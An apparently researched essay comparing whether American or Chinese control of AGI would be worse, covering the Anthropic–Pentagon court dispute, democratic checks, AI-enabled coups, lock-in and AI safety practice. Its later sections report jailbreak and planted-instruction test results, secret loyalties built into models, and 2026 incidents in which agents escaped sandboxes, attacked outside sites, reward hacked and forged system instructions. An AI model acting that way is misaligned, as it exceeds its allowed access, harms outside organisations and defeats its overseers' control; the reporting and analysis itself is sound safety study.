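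The two courts read some of the same evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that lives would be lost if a model refused to cooperate mid-mission. The US District Court for the Northern District of California had found that the refusals involved a general commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

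The case was still open in late November 2026. Lin's injunction blocked the wider measures, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

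The outcome also leaves the limits on the Pentagon's use of AI unclear. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is right, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

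Both sides of the debate over whether China would be worse can cite this case. A president tried to cripple a company that had refused him, agencies obeyed him at once, and the company waited six months for a final ruling in its favour. In April, the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the Pentagon's order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". Judges who defer to the executive in wartime might defer even more over an AGI that the government considered decisive.

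Still, Anthropic could defy the president in public and take him to court. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. The company listed its shares in November. By contrast, after Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in 2020, the authorities halted Ant's share listing within two weeks. Ma did not sue, and he stayed out of public view for months.

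### How strong are American checks now?

Two organisations that rate democracies place the United States far ahead of China but report a recent American decline. Freedom House, an American non-profit, gave the United States 81 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in its 2026 edition, three fewer than the year before, and gave China 9. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that combines the judgments of thousands of country experts, judges the American decline more harshly. Its *Democracy Report 2026* lowered the United States from 20th to 51st of 179 countries for liberal democracy and, for the first time in more than 50 years, did not classify it as a liberal democracy. The report still counts the United States as an electoral democracy, while it classifies China as a closed autocracy, meaning a country without meaningful multiparty elections for its national leadership.

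The two use different methods. V-Dem's index heavily weights whether courts and the legislature restrain the executive, so it falls sharply when a president ignores Congress. Expert ratings also involve judgment, and some of the experts may be reacting to Trump himself. But the argument for American control depends on the same constraints that V-Dem measures. V-Dem found an especially sharp fall in Congress's ability to constrain the president, and no comparable fall in the quality of elections.

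A defender of the United States can reply that an administration is temporary and the constitutional system is much older. That reply holds for most policies, but it would be less reassuring if AGI arrived under a president who wanted to stay in power, because the argument for American control assumes that he will have to leave.

### What about everyone else?

Most people are citizens of neither country, and American checks protect them much less than they protect Americans. A Brazilian cannot vote for Congress, and a foreigner living abroad usually has little chance of using the US Constitution to stop the American government from spying on him. Even the limits in the Anthropic dispute treated Americans and foreigners differently. The company refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, but Amodei wrote that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. OpenAI's ban also refers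 to domestic surveillance, so neither company's limits would do much for Tomás B.

The United States has also used force abroad much more often than China. Since 2001 it has fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and bombed several other countries. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that they used Anthropic's Claude in the operation. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, even after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to CNBC, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam, although its forces have since killed Vietnamese sailors in the South China Sea and Indian soldiers on the Himalayan border.

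The US government can also punish individual foreigners through the financial system. In 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, and Francesca Albanese, a UN expert who had accused Israel of genocide. Such sanctions can cut a person off from banks, payment cards and American online services. Officials need time to prepare them, so for now the government sanctions a limited number of people. An AGI could search the world's public statements for critics and prepare a case against each one.

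China coerces foreigners too. It restricted Australian exports in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and since 2023 the Hong Kong police have offered bounties of HK$1 million for activists living abroad. It claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A person in Taipei or Manila has good reason to fear a Chinese AGI more than an American one, while a person in Caracas or Tehran may reasonably fear an American one more.

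China's record since 1979 may also reflect its limited military reach. For most of that period it had neither the distant bases nor the navy to fight far from home, and an AGI could remove that constraint. The comparison still has some value as evidence, since China has become much stronger without fighting a major war. But forty years of restraint by a weaker state are poor evidence of how it would behave if it could dominate everyone.

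An American who claims to be racing on the world's behalf cannot assume that other countries want America to win. In Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries, median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. A year earlier the United States had led by 39% to 32%. Gallup asked about the current leaders, so a change of president could reverse the result again. The surveys also did not measure whom people would trust with an AGI.

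### Would the checks survive AGI?

Every check described so far depends on people. A court order has no effect unless officials carry it out, reporters learn about abuses from employees who leak, and a president who loses an election leaves partly because soldiers and police would not help him stay. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

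Autocrats depend on cooperation too. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's elite 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party imprisoned him and found other commanders to carry out the massacre, but a ruler who faced a hundred such generals would have had to give way.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Someone who wants to seize power today needs the help of many people, any of whom can refuse. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, he may need very few. The three researchers describe several ways in which this could happen:

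- A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. They would not resign, leak or refuse an order to fire on a crowd.
- Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty. If those systems then helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might deploy them without knowing whom they served.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and gain an overwhelming advantage in hacking, planning or weapons development before anyone else could respond.

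A coup might need only a modest force of loyal robots rather than a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. The danger also extends beyond presidents, because the head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government later buys. That gives the Pentagon a serious reason to worry about its suppliers, even though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

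The argument applies to both countries, but the United States has stronger checks to lose. Suppose, as a made-up example, that either country's leader has a 30% chance of attempting a grave abuse of AGI, and that American checks stop 80% of attempts while Chinese checks stop 20%. The chance of a successful abuse is then 6% in the United States and 24% in China. If AGI makes the checks in both countries half as effective, the chances rise to 18% and 27%, and the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. If AGI removes the checks altogether, the chance is 30% in both countries.

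The last case is possible, but AGI seems unlikely to take over the army, ministries and courts all at once. An American president who wanted to rule alone would have to replace a great many people while Congress, the states and rival AI companies could still object. In China, the party already commands the army and the courts, so Xi would not have to overturn anything, and automation would free him from needing the cooperation of the party's members. This difference should preserve some American advantage, at least during the transition. That advantage would be smaller if the transition took less time than courts need to rule.

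Elections would also affect who held power in the United States when AGI arrived. They make American misuse less likely if voters tend to reject leaders who would abuse such power, but voters sometimes elect such leaders. If AGI arrived one presidency later, a very different person might control it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments and companies to act before AI systems take over these jobs. They recommend training AI to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. AI systems that refused would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire. The proposal is more likely to be debated publicly in the United States than in China, where the party is unlikely to welcome an army that can refuse its orders. But American law may not help it much. According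 to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company cannot alter a model after delivery. If that ruling stands, the Pentagon may treat an AI's ability to refuse as a reason not to buy it.

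## What kind of long-term future would each country tend to fix in place?

People living under a bad government have always been able to hope that it would end. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors abandoned most of his economic policies within a few years. AGI might remove that hope by causing lock-in, in which a set of rulers, values or institutions stays in place for a very long time.

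To last, a regime has to preserve its aims, carry them out and prevent disruption. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses how AGI could help with each. AI officials could work from an exact digital record of the founders' wishes, would not grow old, and could watch for rebellion everywhere at once. The paper also lists some of the things that upset past regimes, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. A state that already dominated the world would have much less to fear from any of them.

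*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares an AGI-enforced constitution to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and giving them the final say on what the US Constitution means. Madison owned slaves, so locking in American institutions could preserve terrible mistakes too. Lock-in may also come soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years, and expects several new ways of making power permanent to follow in quick succession.

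If a regime might last for thousands of years, its present policies matter less than its ability to notice and correct moral errors. Neither country has been quick to do this. The United States abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war, and southern states enforced racial segregation by law for about another century. China limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until 2016, and officials forced many women to have abortions. But American abolitionists and civil-rights campaigners could publish, organise and eventually win votes, at least in part of the country. In China, reform has usually had to wait until the leaders changed their minds or died. It might never come if AI kept a ruler in power and advanced medicine kept him alive.

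### Would life under a permanent CCP be bad?

OscarD (2025) considers this question in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. OscarD is not American, and wondered whether supporting the United States was just a result of having more American friends than Chinese ones. The essay takes a fairly utilitarian view, judging a future by how well the beings in it fare, and tentatively concludes that the average person might fare quite well under a CCP with superintelligence.

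OscarD calls the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans deeply tragic but doubts that it would count for much in a future with trillions of people, because most of them would be culturally Han Chinese. This is partly because the Chinese Communist Party might have assimilated the minorities by force. But the persecution is also evidence of how the party treats anyone who does not fit in. Even if these minorities no longer existed as distinct peoples, the far future might contain new groups that do not fit in, such as conscious AI systems.

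Central planning has a poor record, but OscarD thinks superintelligence might make it competitive with markets. Market prices combine information that no ministry could collect, and a superintelligent planner might collect and use it nearly as well. It would probably also avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people died. A reader replied that the future economy might be so complicated that some decisions would still be better left to a market. The famine also grew worse because local officials exaggerated their harvests when telling the truth was dangerous. An AI planner trained to repeat slogans could have the same fault, so the party would have to let its AI contradict it.

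In the essay's most doubtful step, OscarD suggests that the party polices speech because it fears losing power, so a party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to do so. If tiny drones could stop any violent uprising, dissidents might be free to say much more than they can today. OscarD is far from confident about this. Authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched, and free speech that cannot change anything may not add much to people's lives.

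The doubt seems justified. The Soviet Union released most of its political prisoners only after Stalin died. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, ended 38 years of martial law in 1987, when it faced a growing opposition and American pressure. Neither change happened because the government had become invulnerable. Under Xi, the CCP tightened its control of the press, universities and the internet while China was richer and stronger than it had been for centuries. Xi may feel less secure than he looks, but the party also restricts things that don't threaten its rule. It has limited children's video gaming and told broadcasters to keep "effeminate" men off television. AGI would also make repression very cheap, so a government might censor everyone for trivial reasons.

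### Moral progress

OscarD expects a future under the CCP to miss most of its potential value, even if life were comfortable. The best possible society is probably very different from any that exists, because people today are probably wrong about some moral questions without knowing it. Societies find such mistakes when people are free to argue for strange ideas. The CCP would allow less of this, so its future would get stuck at "pretty good", which would be an enormous loss in a civilisation spread across many galaxies.

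How much better an American-led future would be than a CCP-led one depends on how good a comfortable but stagnant future would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American-led future has a 30% chance of continued moral progress and a CCP-led one has a 10% chance, and that a future with such progress is worth 100 points. If a stagnant future is worth 5 points, the American-led future has an expected value of 33.5 and the CCP-led one 14.5. If a stagnant future is worth 80 points, the expected values are 86 and 82, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to 4 even though the probabilities are the same.

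OscarD's evidence for the difference in probabilities is that concern for peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future people has grown in recent centuries, and that most of this growth seems to have begun in the West. The West also produced the Atlantic slave trade, colonial empires and Nazism. In China, the Mohist philosophers taught impartial concern for everyone more than 2,000 years before the English utilitarians did. The CCP banned concubinage and forced marriage in 1950, which shows that an autocracy can carry out moral reforms quickly when its leaders want them. It is worse at reforms its leaders do not want, because it lets nobody organise to demand them.

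Chinese people have some room to debate. One contributor to *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, who had run classes at a Chinese university, found that people felt freer to express their views than Westerners usually suppose, except on a short list of censored topics that includes criticism of Xi and the party. In a locked-in future, the party's errors would matter most, and nobody could discuss them openly.

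OscarD also compares charitable giving, which was 0.03% of GDP in China, the lowest of 24 major countries, and 1.44% in the United States. OscarD rightly gives this little weight, because the figures are a better measure of how a society organises help than of how much its people care. Many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do in America, and scandals involving the Red Cross have made some of them wary of donating. When one commenter asked Chinese acquaintances to donate to malaria prevention abroad, they said it was the local government's responsibility.

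Taiwan is better evidence because it shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but is far more liberal. In 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. OscarD concludes that the problem is the CCP's system of government and not "Chinese values". One case cannot settle this, since Taiwan also had 50 years of Japanese rule and decades of American protection. But it was a dictatorship until the late 1980s, and its culture can't have changed completely in the few years before it became a democracy. If institutions are the main cause, China could become much more open, provided AGI didn't fix its present system in place first. America's advantage would depend just as much on keeping its institutions.

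### Would Western pluralism survive?

Drexel (2026) reports in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Americans cannot agree on how to make AI advance American values. By OscarD's argument, this disagreement is a strength as long as nobody can use AGI to end it.

One commenter on OscarD's essay expects AGI to end the variety of values in today's West even without a dictator. People and companies in a market economy have different aims and waste a good deal of effort guarding against one another. Copies of a single AGI would share the same aims and avoid that waste. If they could also do all the work, they would outcompete everyone else.

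The same commenter also feared the opposite outcome, in which Western subcultures leave to found space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. Some of them might be very cruel to the minds they created, and outsiders might be unable to intervene. A liberal society could forbid torture everywhere and leave most other questions open, but it would have to agree on that rule and be able to enforce it before the colonists left. The commenter slightly preferred a future dominated by the CCP, despite their family's history with the party, but considered both futures incredibly risky.

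### Who would get the wealth?

One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expected the CCP to share wealth more equally, and considered this at least 100 times as important as American free speech. The participant said the very rich had taken most of the gains from American productivity growth over the past 50 years, while workers' wages stagnated. With AGI, everyone outside a small oligarchy might at best live on a basic income. The CCP, by contrast, is at least nominally communist, and Xi has run a campaign for "common prosperity".

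The participant who replied that Xi opposes "welfarism" thought Xi sincerely believed in parts of the socialist dream but doubted he would hand out much money. Xi associates welfare with laziness and tells young people to "eat bitterness" because he believes hardship builds character. During downturns his government has usually preferred subsidising strategic industries to helping households buy more. The participant allowed that Xi may simply be worried about the budget, a worry AGI could remove. China is also already very unequal, with hundreds of billionaires.

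Both governments now depend on their people's work and taxes. OscarD worries that once people are no longer economically useful, a state will neglect them unless they keep political power, which requires democracy. American voters could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. The second LessWrong participant thought this plausible and compared it to China's turn to capitalism after Mao, when the party kept its socialist language and changed nearly everything else. China's turn also shows that a one-party state can change course drastically, although it took Mao's death. American voters would have more regular opportunities to change course, but they would have to use them before the owners of AGI became rich enough to control politics.

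People in other countries would depend on the winner's generosity. One American in the discussion said that many American intellectuals object to "America First", while people the commenter had talked to in China were confused about what other policy a country could have. But this is an impression from a few conversations, and the US government closed its main foreign-aid agency in 2025. Tomás B. has little reason to count on a share of the wealth from either side.

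### A survey on eternal punishment

The commenter who feared space colonies also pointed out that some people think certain acts, and even thoughts, deserve eternal punishment, and that this belief is more common in the West. Someone might use superintelligence to try to build a hell. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which a surprising number of people supported the idea.

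The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. One statement in the survey was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two others were proposals for a system to inflict unbearable pain on people who deserve it. The researchers counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. On the statement about hell, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across the different statements, one of the researchers put the share at roughly 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of American respondents.

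One reader concluded that something must have gone wrong with the data, because a table showed a quarter of Chinese respondents saying that at least 58% of all people deserved unbearable pain forever. The researcher replied that the table included people who had failed the checks, and that the figure was 10% in the filtered sample. The reader answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the remaining ones were probably also less reliable than the Americans.

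A member of the survey team pointed out that people clicking at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the main results held up when the team removed the attention checks. By a rough calculation, a random clicker would agree with a statement on the seven-point scale three times in seven and choose "forever" from the 11 options one time in 11, so only about 4% of random clickers would count. Random clicking therefore cannot explain a figure of 16–19%, though a habit of choosing extreme answers might.

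The researchers also recruited the two samples from different websites, Americans from Prolific and Chinese people from Positly. Of the Americans on Prolific, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of Americans on Positly, a share much closer to the national figure. The survey may therefore understate how many Americans hold vengeful views. It is weak evidence that the American public is less vengeful than the Chinese public, and it gives no good reason to think Americans are much more vengeful. Public opinion would also matter less in a country where a few party leaders controlled the AGI.

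### How the answer depends on one's ethics

A utilitarian who agrees with OscarD about moral progress will prefer an American lead, because to them a small improvement in the chance of an excellent future outweighs almost everything else. A utilitarian who thinks most people mainly need health, security and a fair income may see little difference, or may prefer China if it would share more.

For a liberal who values freedom in itself, happiness under permanent CCP rule would not make up for being unable to vote the party out. OscarD acknowledges that the CCP looks considerably worse if one values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake. But this liberal's preference for the United States depends on the country remaining free, because a few American billionaires who ruled forever would also be unelected.

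People who mainly fear the worst outcomes may rank the two countries differently again. *AMA Tobias Baumann, Center for Reducing Suffering*, a question-and-answer session, includes the researcher David Althaus's idea of an "N-ratio", the weight a person gives to suffering compared with happiness. A person with an N-ratio of N values a future with H units of happiness and S units of suffering at H − N × S. For example, a free and varied future might have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a tightly controlled one 50 and 4. Someone with an N-ratio of 1 would value the free future at 90 and the controlled one at 46, while someone with an N-ratio of 10 would value them at 0 and 10. Above an N-ratio of about 8.3, a person would prefer the controlled future.

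A tightly controlled future might still contain more suffering than a free one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. The figure for democracies depends on which killings one blames on them. In discussion of the paper, a critic brought up the killing of suspected communists in Indonesia in the 1960s, which Western democracies supported. The reply was that those democracies had betrayed their liberal principles, and that the principles had not caused the killing. That is a reasonable defence of liberalism, but anyone predicting what an American government would do with AGI also has to take such betrayals into account.

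The CCP has changed since Mao. The fanaticism researchers describe today's party as pragmatic and technocratic, and guess that only 5–25% of its members are true believers. They also count its lack of religious fanaticism in its favor, because they think such fanaticism could lead to some of the worst futures. But they think an authoritarian state can become totalitarian much more easily than a democracy can, because it already has much of the machinery. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst futures might therefore expect Xi's successors to be acceptable and still prefer the United States, because one of them could be another Mao.

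## Whose developers take more care over safety?

An AGI that nobody could control would serve neither the American nor the Chinese government. Comparing the two countries therefore requires asking whose developers are more likely to keep control of what they build. Nobody has built an AGI yet, so the evidence comes from how companies handle their current, weaker systems.

### Grading the companies

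The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, campaigns against large-scale dangers from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of Beijing, then graded the companies against absolute standards, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

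| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
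| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last. Three American companies scored well above every Chinese one, but xAI (0.65 out of a possible 4.3) scored below both Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87). The five American companies averaged 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap only about half as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI.

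American and Chinese companies score closest on current harms. The letter grades in that domain, converted into points, average about 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese. The domain covers how models score on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards resist tampering, and each company's record of incidents and military work. Most of the other domains depend more on what a company publishes about itself, and the American companies do much better in those.

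A company that says little will therefore get low grades even if it is careful in private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. To make the comparison fairer, the institute's staff gave the graders a summary of Chinese regulation, which requires some things that American companies do voluntarily. The graders concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected those rules rather than the companies' own initiative. They described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

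### Written rules and published tests

A frontier safety policy is a company's set of rules for its most dangerous models. The company names the capabilities it fears, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them and what safeguards it will then require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares early policies that also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards fall short. All five American companies in the table have published a frontier safety policy, but none of the three Chinese companies has.

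Chinese companies have made collective promises instead. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments much like those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the pledge in 2025. By then, compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven everywhere, and none of their Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

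The closest Chinese equivalent to an American policy came from outside these companies. In 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, published a framework covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend work. The laboratory builds its own models, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not obliged to follow its framework.

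American policies have also become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, sometimes making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. These are serious faults, but outsiders could see the companies weakening their pledges because the pledges were public. DeepSeek has not published a policy that outsiders could check in this way.

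System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, show a similar difference. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

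The 3.6% figure is hard to interpret because it counts minor variants alongside flagship models. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, which publish system cards only for some major launches. Chinese companies may also test in private. It is more informative that no Chinese flagship has a full set of published danger tests, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published such tests.

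### Does China have a safety community?

In the 2025 discussion under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter argued that Chinese labs often seemed not to be thinking about safety at all. The commenter asked where to find China's equivalents of METR, of the British and American government institutes that test AI, and of scientists like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton who warn of extinction, and whether anyone had resigned from a Chinese lab in protest.

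China already had such scientists. Zeng Yi signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton. A year before the commenter asked, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety and identified 11 key research groups.

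The claim about institutions was closer to the truth. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations that represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

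Other Chinese bodies do some of that work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, runs safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register for them. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from several countries, which makes Concordia China's closest equivalent to METR. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also leads the national standards committee's working group on AI safety.

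Official interest in loss of control has grown too, from a low level. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but made it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026 the committee's latest safety framework listed models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission, but the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. That month Zeng wrote in a newspaper for party officials that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until its controllability is guaranteed.

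The biggest remaining difference may be money. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western philanthropists give AI safety $250–600 million a year, while independent groups in China have "basically no money". One or two Chinese billionaires could change that, but the country's charity law puts giving under party leadership and steers it towards approved causes such as schools and hospitals. A law on foreign non-profits makes it hard for outsiders to fill the gap. Safety work therefore falls to state institutions with other duties. Young researchers have few places to spend years on ideas that officials don't yet find useful, though much of Western alignment research began with such ideas.

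Some staff at American labs have protested publicly over safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". No comparable resignation from a leading Chinese lab is widely known. This is weak evidence that Chinese staff are content, because speaking out is riskier in China and the Future of Life Institute's graders urged all three Chinese companies to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. The graders also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

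### What happens when outsiders test the models?

The US government's CAISI tested security in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow hostile instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

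For *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, researchers at China Media Project, a critical outlet, got similar results with much simpler methods. In about five minutes, they obtained accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had long since fixed the weakness, and it closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek says that a separate "risk control system" catches what its model misses, but the researchers tested DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running. They gave no success rates, so their test doesn't show how often the trick works.

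The US government and the China Media Project might be suspected of looking for faults in Chinese models, but Concordia has no such motive. Its risk index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports consistently low risk scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families over a year of releases. Scores for the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, which suggests that Chinese developers were improving.

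These results mostly concern misuse, in which a model does what a malicious person asks. A model that refuses to explain how to make anthrax may still break its developer's rules to finish a task. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter suggest that developers are making less progress on this second problem. In May 2026 the newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that risk indices had risen severalfold.

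### The American escapes of 2026

The most serious known failures of control happened at the companies with the best grades. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out through an internal tool for installing software, which had internet access, and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

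Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models, Mythos 5, wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Both companies took care to test whether their models could hack but were careless about containing the tests.

The companies then slowed down. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models in September, after another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access.

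These pauses show that a leading company can withstand stopping, at least for a few weeks. They are also hard to reconcile with the companies' retreat from written promises to pause. One explanation is that executives will stop after an embarrassing accident but don't want to commit to stopping in advance. That offers some protection if small accidents happen first, but none if a system's first serious escape is irreversible.

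### Would a Chinese lab disclose an escape?

No Chinese company has reported anything like the attack on Hugging Face. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched the companies' technical papers and found agents that had misbehaved for the same reason as OpenAI's. They were reward hacking, which means raising their score in a way their developers didn't intend.

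Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training. Agents at Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek used whatever network access they had to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the developers denied it access through other channels. It also tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside organisation, and Colville knows of no independent evidence that either has happened.

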